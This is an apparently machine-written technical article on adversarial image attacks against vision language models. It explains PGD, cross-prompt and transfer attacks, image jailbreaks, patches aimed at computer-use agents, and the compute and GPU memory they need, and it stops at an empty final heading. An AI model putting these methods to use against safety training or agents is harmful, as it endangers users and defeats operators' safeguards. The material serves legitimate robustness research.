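# Gradient-based attacks on vision language models compared with cheaper alternatives: compute cost and success

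## How vision language models read images, and how attacks on them are measured

A vision language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial examples. Anyone can download the weights of others, such as Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and medical scans, moderate content and operate software from screenshots. Many papers call them "large vision-language models" (LVLMs) or "multimodal LLMs".

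An adversarial attack on a VLM is an input designed to make the model answer wrongly or misbehave. In the classic form, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of an ordinary picture by following the model's gradient, which measures how much the output would shift if each pixel value changed a little. Computing that gradient takes the model's weights and a fair amount of hardware. In less demanding methods, an attacker can take gradients from a small stand-in model, train a network that produces altered images directly, send trial images to the model and learn from its answers, or write words into the picture. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists defensive uses for these attacks, including hardening CAPTCHAs, protecting faces in photographs and keeping images out of AI training sets.

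### One image through a VLM

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* shows how PaliGemma 2, a small open VLM, processes a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?"

Software first resizes the photograph to the fixed size the encoder expects, here 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so the resized image consists of 150,528 numbers. The encoder then cuts the image into a fixed grid of square patches. There are 196 patches (14 × 14) if each is 16 pixels wide, and 49 if each is 32 pixels wide. Because the grid does not move with the content, shifting a picture by a pixel or two changes what falls into every patch. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues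 (2026) found that the gradient changes sharply under such shifts, which makes attacks harder.

The encoder turns each patch into a vector, and the vectors exchange information over many layers. PaliGemma 2 uses an encoder called SigLIP; CLIP, an older related encoder, is even more common. Both were trained on huge collections of captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The connector converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. It can be a single linear layer, a small multi-layer network, or a more elaborate module that condenses the patches into fewer vectors.

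The output is a set of image tokens, vectors of the same kind as those that represent pieces of words. PaliGemma 2 joins them to the tokens of the question and passes the sequence to its language model, Gemma 2. (A few designs, such as OpenFlamingo, keep the image vectors separate and feed them into the language model through extra layers.) Gemma 2 gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the program picks the token with the highest score, which for the red light is "stop". For a longer answer, the program repeats the scoring and selection for each token.

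Two features of this design help attackers. First, pixel values vary almost smoothly, whereas text comes in discrete tokens, and *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Rong and colleagues, 2025) calls the image input a weak link for that reason. Second, developers reuse encoders. Of the 13 open models tabulated in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), nine use either CLIP ViT-L or EVA ViT-g. Developers also commonly freeze the encoder while they train the rest of the model, as Ye and colleagues note, so the encoder in the finished VLM may be identical to the public copy. Liu and colleagues' table is two years old, and some newer model families, such as InternVL, have their own encoders.

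### What the attacker can reach

A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture and weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight VLM has white-box access to it, as does the developer of a closed model.

The surveys define the middle level differently. For Ye and colleagues, a gray-box attacker knows the architecture or some intermediate features but lacks the full weights and gradients. Liu and colleagues include an attacker who can take gradients through the vision encoder alone. Their case is useful for comparing how much compute attacks need, because it separates out an attacker who has only the vision encoder's weights. A company that connects a public CLIP encoder to a privately fine-tuned language model is exposed to this kind of attacker.

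Black-box attackers can see at most the model's answers. The GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models are black-box to outsiders, who reach them through a paid interface. Someone who posts an altered picture on a web page, without knowing which model will process it, doesn't even see the answers. Such an attacker can optimise the image on open models, called surrogates, and hope that it also works on the target model. This is called a transfer attack.

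Whether an attack is white-box or black-box depends on the access the attacker uses, not on the model. Shahgir and colleagues treat six open-weight VLMs as black boxes, although they could have computed gradients. A success rate on Qwen3-VL could therefore come from either kind of attack.

### Wrong, wrong in a chosen way, or jailbroken

An untargeted attack on the picture of the red light succeeds if the altered image makes the model give any wrong answer. A targeted attack has to produce a particular answer. NVIDIA made PaliGemma 2 output "go", and then "eject", which a stop-or-go system would not be designed to handle. If f is the model, x′ is the altered image and L is a loss that measures how far an answer is from a given text, the targeted attacker looks for the x′ that minimises L(f(x′), y_target). The untargeted attacker looks for the x′ that maximises L(f(x′), y), where y is the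 right answer. In transfer papers the target is usually a second picture. For example, the attacker might alter a photograph of a harbour so that the victim model describes it as a child eating cake, which is what the second picture shows.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request that its safety training should make it refuse. When the input is an image, what the picture shows hardly matters. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make models comply with a collection of harmful requests, so that one image would work for many requests.

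Papers often report all of these outcomes as "attack success", which is a mistake because some kinds of attack seem to transfer to other models much better than others. Zhao and colleagues optimised images on four CLIP encoders and got GPT-6 Astra to describe the chosen target in 60% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 97%. Schaeffer and colleagues tested image jailbreaks on more than 40 open VLMs. The jailbreaks always succeeded on the models used for optimisation but hardly ever on others, even those with the same vision encoder. The only partial exceptions were near-copies of the attacked model. The two studies are not a controlled comparison because they differ in the models attacked, years and methods, but these differences are unlikely to fully explain such a large gap.

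This may be because the goals depend on different parts of the model. To change a caption, the attacker has to change how the encoder represents the picture, and encoders trained on similar captioned images seem to represent pictures in fairly similar ways. A jailbreak has to make the language model produce a long answer that it was trained not to give, and the way image tokens lead to that behaviour may be specific to each VLM.

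Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a more formal version in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They consider two networks that compute the same function with different internal vectors. Any change to the shared input harms both equally, but a change to the internal vectors of one generally won't transfer to the other unless their geometries align. They argue that text is the shared input of VLMs, while an image acts more like a change to internal vectors. This fits the jailbreak results, and they did get image jailbreaks to transfer between VLMs whose vectors after the connector were similar enough. Their account explains the caption attacks only if the geometries of commercial encoders align with those of public ones, which nobody outside the companies can check directly.

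### The perturbation budget

Without a limit on the changes, an attacker could swap in another picture. Most pixel attacks therefore use a perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 16/255, which some papers write as ε = 16, lets a value of 120 move to anything between 104 and 136, and a value of 5 to anything between 0 and 21, since no value can fall below zero. The limit applies to each of the 150,528 values separately, and all of them may change at once.

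Common budgets are 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and success rates measured at different budgets are not directly comparable. In tests by Shahgir and colleagues, a transfer attack called PRAFAttack succeeded on 61.6% of image pairs at 16/255 and on 22.5% at 8/255.

Papers often describe these changes as imperceptible, which overstates the case at a budget of 16. Zhao and colleagues showed people 25 altered and 25 clean images. The viewers picked out 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at 8. Visibility also varies between attacks with the same budget. In a second study, ten people looked at images from four attacks, all at 16, and marked the half they thought most disturbed. They marked 84% of the images from AnyAttack and about 30% of those from the two least conspicuous attacks.

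Some attacks fall outside this scheme. An adversarial patch can change the pixels in a small region of the image by any amount, and a typographic attack adds readable text to the image. Both are visible, so a comparison with pixel attacks has to consider visibility separately.

### Counting successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that meet a stated test. For the traffic light, the test is simply whether the output is "go". Free descriptions are harder to score, and papers on transfer attacks mostly use a caption-similarity test. The victim VLM captions the target image and then the altered image. A language model, called the judge model, scores the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a success.

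Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) published the instructions for their judge in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. A score of 0.3 to 0.5 means the captions share a general theme, 0.5 to 0.7 means they share a subject but details are missing, and 0.8 or more means they describe the same subject in closely related words. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success, while Shahgir and colleagues require at least 0.5, and the choice of threshold changes the reported success rate considerably. Li and colleagues also introduced a keyword test, in which people label each target image with a few words ("kid, eating, cake") and the score is the share of those words that appear, in some form, in the victim model's description. This test depends less on the judge's discretion, though a language model still matches the words.

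Jailbreak studies also use judges, but ask them a different question. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how harmful and how helpful each answer was. Such scores need a baseline for comparison. In one of their tests, a model scored about 40% under attack and about 30% with no attack.

Many headline success rates, including the 60% for GPT-6 Astra, come from 100 image pairs, so their sampling error is roughly ten percentage points either way. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs, the rate was 53%.

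### Counting costs

The basic unit of compute is one pass through a network. A forward pass computes the output from an input, and a backward pass works back from the output to the pixels to compute the gradient. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so one gradient step takes about as much as three forward passes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step many times. Running 300 steps on three encoders of equal size takes about as much compute as 2,700 forward passes through one encoder.

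Networks differ in size, so researchers count arithmetic operations instead of passes. One TFLOP is a trillion operations. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, in operations per second, but here it means the total number of operations. Shahgir and colleagues calculate that PRAFAttack takes 57 TFLOPs per image at 300 steps.

Seconds per image are easier to grasp but depend on the hardware and on how well the work runs in parallel. On a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, Zhao and colleagues measured 22.0 seconds per image for the older attack of Li and colleagues and 24.1 seconds for a light version of their own. The newer attack does about 3.3 times as much arithmetic on the same encoders, by Zhao and colleagues' own formula, but it took only slightly longer because the card processed the extra work in batches. Their main success rates come from a heavier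 version that uses five times as many crops of each image, so 24.1 seconds is not the time needed to reach those rates.

A forward pass can discard its intermediate results as it goes, but a backward pass needs many of them again, so the GPU has to hold them in memory alongside the model's weights. If they do not fit, a gradient-based attack cannot run without workarounds that slow it down.

A query-based attack improves an image using the victim model's answers instead of gradients, and the effort it takes is measured in queries. Each query costs money, takes time, and leaves a record with the provider. A transfer attack doesn't query the victim model until the attacker uses the finished image.

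Some methods also do most of their computation in advance. Shahgir and colleagues trained a generator called SPARK on 50,400 image pairs, after which it produces a perturbation with about 0.37 TFLOPs. PRAFAttack uses 57, about 150 times as much, but that comparison leaves out SPARK's training. If training takes T TFLOPs, a gradient attack takes g per image and the generator takes c per image, the generator uses less compute in total after T/(g − c) images. With a training run of a million TFLOPs (an invented figure), that would happen after about 17,700 images. A generator therefore suits someone protecting a photo archive better than an attacker who needs a single picture.

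## From image classifiers to vision language models: projected gradient descent

Pixel attacks on VLMs grew out of attacks on image classifiers, networks that give a picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that would make a classifier f give a picture x some chosen label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

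Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, m is the number of pixel values, and the last condition keeps each value between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is infeasible for a deep network, so Szegedy and colleagues used a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the classifier's loss for the label l. They adjusted the weight until the classifier gave the altered picture that label.

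They succeeded on every picture they tried. AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The direction of a change mattered far more than its size. On handwritten digits, a classifier still got 51% right under random noise that made the digits hardly readable, but 0% under optimised changes about one-sixteenth as large.

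A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) offered an explanation. A linear unit multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε × n × the average size of a weight. For PaliGemma 2's input, n is 150,528, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the sum. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If the weights are of similar size, the total random change is typically about 388 (√n) times the contribution of one pixel value, instead of 150,528 times.

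Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear around a given picture for the gradient to play the part of the weights. This gave them the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here L is the loss, θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The gradient ∇ₓL contains one number per pixel value, and the sign function reduces each to +1 or −1 (or 0, if the gradient is exactly zero). FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas L-BFGS needs many. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to make one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. But they used a large budget, 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020). That is about 64/255, four times the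 largest budget in common use against VLMs. Goodfellow and colleagues defended this budget by saying that the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them.

### Many small steps

The weakness of FGSM is that it relies on one gradient, computed at the original picture. Once all the pixels have moved, that gradient may no longer point the right way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which recomputes the gradient after each of many smaller steps:

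xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size, usually much smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which clips any pixel value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. In the version set out in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), the projection also keeps every value within the valid pixel range. The name is slightly confusing, since the formula climbs the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe it as descent on the negative loss.

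In this example, one red value in the photograph of the traffic light starts at 200. A budget of 8/255 lets the attack move it to any value from 192 to 208. The step size is 3, and the gradients below are invented.

| Step | Value before | Gradient | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | +0.8 | 203 | 203 |
| 2 | 203 | +0.002 | 206 | 206 |
| 3 | 206 | +0.3 | 209 | 208 |
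| 4 | 208 | −0.1 | 205 | 205 |
| 5 | 205 | +0.05 | 208 | 208 |

The gradient in step 2 is 400 times smaller than in step 1, but the value moves just as far because the update uses only the gradient's sign. Clipping takes effect in step 3. In step 4 the gradient has changed sign, which can happen because the other 150,527 values have also changed.

Attackers often start PGD from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested whether a bad starting point could ruin the attack by restarting PGD 100,000 times around single pictures from two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). The runs ended at quite different images, but their final losses were close together, and the loss levelled off after a small number of steps. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Two datasets of very small pictures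 are limited support for such a broad conjecture, and the evidence from VLMs, discussed below, is less clear-cut.

There are many refinements, of which two are common in work on VLMs. With momentum, the attacker doesn't follow the latest gradient alone. *Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019) gives the update as

gᵗ⁺¹ = μ · gᵗ + ε · ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₂

where g is a running direction, μ sets how much of the old direction to keep, and ε here scales the new gradient. A gradient that flips back and forth, as in step 4 above, then has less effect on the path. Momentum can speed up the attack and also help the image transfer to other models.

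The other refinement changes the step size during the run. Small steps are too slow at the beginning and large ones overshoot near the end, so APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still improving. If it isn't, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. Researchers therefore don't have to tune the step size α for every model, and a poor choice of α is less likely to make a model look robust when it isn't.

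### From a label to an answer

A classifier gives each label a probability. PaliGemma 2 gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. When the answer is a single token, as with the traffic light, an attacker can treat the vocabulary as a long list of labels and use PGD almost unchanged.

Longer answers need a different loss. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With q for the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer y, the loss is

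L(x, q, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, q, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The targeted attacker minimises L(x + δ, q, y_target) and the untargeted attacker maximises L(x + δ, q, y), where δ is the perturbation and every |δᵢ| ≤ ε. If no correct answer is available, y can be the answer the model gave for the clean image.

In the PGD formula, the targeted attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it. Nothing else changes.

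The attacker can compute this loss without having the model generate any text. They append the target answer to the prompt and run a single forward pass, which gives the probability of each target token given the tokens before it. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) optimised images against several open VLMs in this way.

An untargeted attack has a simple loss but no obvious definition of success. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision with questions from VQA v2, a benchmark that provides reference answers to questions about photographs. Without reference answers, researchers may have to count any change in the text as a success, even a change from "a red light" to "red light".

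### The path of the gradient

The backward pass starts at the logits. Suppose PaliGemma 2 gives "stop" a probability of 0.75 and "go" 0.20, and the loss is −log p(go). The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is that token's probability, minus 1 for the target token. It is +0.75 for "stop" and −0.80 for "go", so the attacker can reduce the loss by lowering the "stop" logit and raising the "go" logit.

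But the attacker can't set logits directly. The pass therefore continues backwards through every layer of Gemma 2 until it reaches the positions of the image tokens, which are the only route from the picture to the answer. It then runs back through the connector and every layer of SigLIP to the pixels. If E is the encoder, C the connector and h = C(E(x)) the image tokens, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL = J_Eᵀ · J_Cᵀ · ∇ₕL

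J_E and J_C are the matrices of derivatives of the encoder and the connector, and ᵀ means transpose. The factor ∇ₕL contains all the information the attacker gets from the language model. Calculating it takes most of the computation in a typical VLM, since the language model is usually much larger than the encoder. The attack never changes the model's weights.

In its demonstration, NVIDIA used a slightly simpler loss, the logit of "stop" minus the logit of "go". Because softmax divides all probabilities by the same total, this difference equals the logarithm of p(stop)/p(go). NVIDIA published the logits at every fourth step of a 20-step run, from which the odds follow:

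| Step | Logit of "stop" | Logit of "go" | p(go) / p(stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 66 |
| 12 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 730 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 13.8 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 3,400 |

The answer flipped between steps 4 and 8. Most of the later change came from suppressing the right answer, "stop", whose logit fell by 7.6 between steps 4 and 20, while the logit of "go" rose by only 1.9. Progress slowed sharply towards the end, much as Mądry and colleagues saw with classifiers.

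This loss only guarantees that "go" beats "stop". In principle a third token could beat both, though none did here. The same procedure also produced "eject", an answer that a classifier with only the labels "stop" and "go" could never give. But the demonstration covers one picture and one prompt, and NVIDIA's post doesn't give a perturbation budget, so the 20 steps are little evidence of how hard the model is to attack under a strict limit.

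NVIDIA also considered attackers who control only part of the picture, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot that a computer-use agent will read. For these attackers the altered image is

x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ p

M is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, p is the content of the patch, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker still computes the gradient through the whole model but uses only the part inside the mask.

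An attacker can place a patch exactly where planned on a screenshot, but can't place a printed sticker that precisely. NVIDIA considers its own patches too brittle to work as stickers because their placement must be accurate to the pixel. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, moves, rotates and relights the patch at random during optimisation so that it works on average over many conditions, but this requires more gradients for each useful step.

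### Continuous pixels, discrete words

An attacker with the weights could also compute gradients for the prompt instead of the image. This works much less well, because text consists of tokens from a fixed list, while pixel values can be changed in small steps, such as from 200 to 201. If the attacker moves the vector for "red" slightly in the direction given by the gradient, there will usually be no token at the new position.

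Images are easier to optimize than text because similar images give similar losses, so many small improvements add up. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difference. Thirty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 10¹³⁵ combinations, but a budget of 8/255 allows far more, with up to 17 values for each of the 150,528 numbers in the picture.

Carlini and colleagues showed that the text optimisers of the time often missed working prompts. They built test cases on GPT-2, an early language model, for which a brute-force search had already found a working prompt, so any failure was due to a weak attack. The better of two published text attacks solved 11.1% of the cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Against Vicuna, a chat model with some safety training, neither attack triggered toxic words more than 8% of the time. Image attacks with the same aim succeeded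 every time on the VLMs in the study, two of which use Vicuna as their language model.

The image attacks had some advantages in this comparison. They started from random noise instead of a photograph and had practically no limit on how far they could change it, although the final changes were small. The text attacks could alter only 30 tokens. Carlini and colleagues expected better text optimisers to break text-only models too, and part of the gap in 2023 was probably due to immature methods, but image attacks still have the advantage of a smooth input.

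### What a classifier attack doesn't have to deal with

A classifier returns one label, but a VLM may write several paragraphs. Even if every token of a 50-token target has a probability of 99%, a model that samples its answers will produce the whole text only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605). The attack is easier if the model always chooses the most likely token, because each target token then only needs to rank first. But one wrong token early on can still change the rest of the answer. Carlini and colleagues avoided this problem by optimising only the beginning of the answer. Once the model had begun a harmful answer, it generally continued.

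In *Revisiting CroPA*, Mittal, Pandey and colleagues (2025) suggest that architecture also matters. They think BLIP-2 is easier to steer because it integrates the image more deeply, while the image's influence fades as LLaVA or OpenFlamingo generates text. This may be right for OpenFlamingo, which feeds in image vectors through separate layers. It is less convincing for LLaVA, which, like BLIP-2, passes image tokens to an ordinary language model together with the text.

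Image preprocessing can also remove an attacker's changes before they reach the encoder. For example, halving a picture's width and height can average each block of four pixels into one, so changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 cancel out. Attackers who know the resizing method can include it in the gradient path, since common methods are differentiable. Those who don't know it have to optimise over several possible methods.

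Many newer VLMs also cut large pictures into tiles, encode each tile separately, and add a shrunken copy of the whole picture. Each pixel then affects the answer at two scales, and the tile boundaries depend on the picture's dimensions. Cropping a few rows can move every boundary. Zhao and colleagues found that even small shifts of that kind change the gradient sharply.

Rounding matters mostly for very small perturbations. PGD produces fractional pixel values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, so any change smaller than 0.5 disappears when the image is saved. A famous example is Goodfellow and colleagues' panda, which a classifier took for a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the perturbation exists only in the 32-bit numbers at the network's input and doesn't alter the 8-bit picture. At a budget of 8 or 16, rounding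 usually does little harm because it moves each value by at most 0.5. Attackers can also round during optimisation and check that the image still works.

A few models are harder to attack with PGD because they convert images into discrete tokens. Meta's Chameleon, for instance, replaces the vector for each part of an image with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A small change in the pixels often leaves the nearest entry the same, and then it has no effect. The gradient through this lookup is zero almost everywhere, so plain PGD can't use it. An attacker can treat the lookup as smooth during the backward pass, but the resulting gradient is only approximate, and the finished image still has to work with the real lookup. This brings back some of the difficulty of optimising text. A larger change can still move a vector to another entry, so the lookup is no guarantee of robustness.

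### One image for many prompts

NVIDIA's attacker knew the prompt would be "should I stop or go?", but someone who posts an altered photograph online doesn't know what users will ask about it. *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (Luo, Gu and colleagues, 2024) found that an image optimised for one prompt has very limited success with others.

The obvious fix is to optimise over k prompts at once:

minimise Σᵢ L(x + δ, qᵢ, y_target), with i running from 1 to k

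Luo and colleagues tried this with 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 prompts. Going from one prompt to five helped considerably, but going beyond ten helped little, presumably because the extra prompts were too similar to the ones already in the set.

Their own method, the Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA), makes the prompts harder instead of more numerous:

minimise over δ, maximise over η: L(x + δ, q + η, y_target)

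Here η is a change to the vectors that represent the prompt. At each step, the algorithm picks a prompt at random, computes the loss, and changes the image to make the target answer more likely. Every few steps it also changes the prompt's vectors to make the target answer less likely. It then clips the image back into the budget. After the last step, the attacker keeps only the image, which now has to work with ordinary prompts. Ordinary prompts should be easier to overcome, since η could give the vectors values that no real sentence produces.

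Mądry and colleagues used the same min-max structure to defend classifiers, training a model's weights against the worst perturbation that PGD could find. CroPA replaces the weights with the image and the perturbation with the prompt.

Luo and colleagues tested CroPA on OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP with a budget of 16/255. The target answer was usually "unknown", which could also stop a model from extracting personal details from a photograph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model's answer matched the target exactly. CroPA beat the simpler method on all three models at every number of prompts. The meaning of the target didn't seem to matter much. "Not sure", a natural reply to a question about a picture, was much harder to induce than "metaphor".

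The images transferred poorly to other models. Success was near zero between models with clearly different architectures and around 10% between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, which have similar vision encoders but different language models. Attacks that match images in the encoder's vector space, without using a language model, have transferred much better.

Mittal and colleagues reproduced the work and confirmed its four main claims. CroPA beat the simpler methods across target texts and numbers of prompts, improved with more steps, and still beat them when the prompt also included worked examples. They also found that it was especially weak when the prompt asked for a classification or a caption rather than an answer to a question. Altering 50 images took more than six hours on a 48 GB GPU, or over seven minutes per image, and used 95% of the GPU's memory.

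Mittal and colleagues report that CroPA's success depends heavily on the initial perturbation, whereas the starting point hardly mattered in the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran. The difference may not be surprising, because making a VLM produce one exact text for every prompt leaves far fewer ways to succeed than pushing a small classifier towards any of nine wrong labels. A conjecture based on the classifier is therefore a weak reason to expect PGD to find the best available image for attacking a VLM.

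Mittal and colleagues address this by giving CroPA a better starting image. They use an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw a picture of what the target text describes. They then run PGD on the vision encoder alone until the altered photograph's vectors resemble those of the drawing, before starting CroPA. This adds 20 to 25 seconds per image, and they report clearly higher success rates. The method should suit targets that can be drawn, but it is less clear how to draw a target such as "unknown".

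The other way to cut the cost is to reuse the result. For a universal perturbation, the attacker adds up the loss over many pictures and looks for a single δ that works on all of them:

minimise Σⱼ L(xⱼ + δ, q, y_target)

Luo and colleagues found that CroPA's perturbations had success rates near zero when tested across both prompts and images, so they are not universal by default. Mittal and colleagues therefore optimised a shared perturbation on blends of several images, to keep it from depending on the details of any one of them. If such a perturbation works on unseen images, applying it to another image takes one addition per pixel value and no gradient computation.

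## What gradients cost: the whole model against the vision encoder alone

Most of the computation in a whole-model attack such as NVIDIA's happens in the language model. The amount depends mainly on how many parameters the model has and how many tokens it processes, so an attacker can estimate the required compute before running the attack.

### The arithmetic of one step

Almost all of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices. For each token, the model multiplies a vector by each matrix, which takes one multiplication and one addition per entry. With P parameters and N tokens, a forward pass therefore takes about 2PN operations.

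The backward pass uses the same matrices, transposed. If a layer computes y = Wx and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg. Computing it takes as many operations as computing Wx. Someone who trains the model also needs the gradient with respect to W, which costs the same again, and this is why people often count a backward pass as two forward passes, as Zhao and colleagues do. An attacker leaves the weights alone and can switch that part off. One step of the attack then costs

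2PN + 2PN = 4PN

LLaVA-1.5 normally turns a picture into 576 image tokens. A short prompt and a target answer bring the total to about 640. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one step takes 4 × 7 billion × 640 floating-point operations, or about 18 TFLOPs. Models that cut large pictures into tiles can have several thousand tokens, and the table uses 4,000 for them. All compute figures are in TFLOPs.

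| Parameters | Tokens | One step | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 640 | 18 | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| 7 billion | 4,000 | 112 | 11,200 | 33,600 |
| 70 billion | 640 | 179 | 17,900 | 53,800 |
| 70 billion | 4,000 | 1,120 | 112,000 | 336,000 |

These estimates leave out attention and the vision encoder. Attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, takes compute that grows with the square of the number of tokens. In a typical 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it adds about 2% to the estimate at 640 tokens and 15% at 4,000. LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, has about 0.3 billion parameters, so a step through it takes about 0.7 TFLOPs, one twenty-sixth of what the language model takes.

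The formula gives 52 TFLOPs for PRAFAttack, the transfer attack mentioned earlier, which takes 300 steps on three encoders of about 86 million parameters each. That is fairly close to the 57 TFLOPs that Shahgir and colleagues calculate. The same number of steps through a whole 7-billion-parameter VLM takes more than 90 times as much arithmetic.

The smaller attacks still take little compute in absolute terms. An A100, a common data-centre GPU, performs at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed, 100 steps would take about six seconds on the 7-billion-parameter model with 640 tokens, and about six minutes on the largest configuration in the table. Actual attacks would take longer, because real programs run well below the maximum speed.

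### Fitting the model into GPU memory

At 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so 7 billion parameters take 14 GB and 70 billion take 140 GB. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, and the larger version of the A100 has 80 GB.

The backward pass also needs activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. If part of a layer applies a nonlinear function y = φ(x), the derivative φ′(x) depends on x, so x must be available when the backward pass reaches that layer. For a matrix multiplication, the backward pass computes Wᵀg, which doesn't contain x. An attacker therefore doesn't have to keep the inputs to matrix multiplications, though training the model would require them.

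The amount varies with the architecture and the software. As a rough guess, suppose that each layer keeps the equivalent of 15 vectors per token. For the 7-billion-parameter model this gives

15 × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes × 32 layers ≈ 3.9 MB per token

That is about 2.5 GB for 640 tokens and 16 GB for 4,000. Older attention code also stores a score for every pair of tokens in every layer, which adds almost 1 GB at 640 tokens and about 33 GB at 4,000. Newer code recomputes these scores instead of storing them. A 24 GB card should therefore have enough memory for an attack on one ordinary photograph, but not on a large tiled picture.

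Training the same model would take far more memory than attacking it. Training with Adam, the usual optimiser, needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages. For 7 billion parameters, that is 112 GB before counting activations. The attacker optimises only the picture, and the gradient for its 150,528 values takes 0.6 MB.

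One way to make a large model fit in memory is gradient checkpointing, which saves only the input to each layer and recomputes everything else during the backward pass. In the 4,000-token example, this cuts the activations from 16 GB to about 1.5 GB. This adds roughly one forward pass per step, so a step takes 6PN operations instead of 4PN, or 50% more. In training, where a step already takes 6PN, checkpointing adds only a third. Apart from rounding, the gradient stays the same.

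Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory they need from 14 GB to 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. This can slow the attack down, because many programs convert the weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication. Rounding the weights also changes the model slightly, and so changes the gradient. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so small errors matter little except for pixels whose gradient is close to zero. But an image optimised on the rounded model may not work on the original, so it needs to be tested there too.

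In float16, a common 16-bit format, the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so gradients much smaller than that become zero. PGD moves each pixel according to the sign of its gradient, so it leaves a pixel unchanged when the gradient is zero. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before the backward pass avoids this without changing any signs.

A model with 70 billion parameters needs at least two 80 GB cards for its 16-bit weights alone. The simplest arrangement puts the early layers on one card and the later layers on the other. The gradient and the total arithmetic don't change, but with a single picture each card sits idle while the other works. Splitting every matrix across the cards keeps them all busy, but they must exchange data in every layer. Neither arrangement makes the attack less precise, so the main drawbacks are the extra hardware and the waiting.

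### Hardware and run times in published attacks

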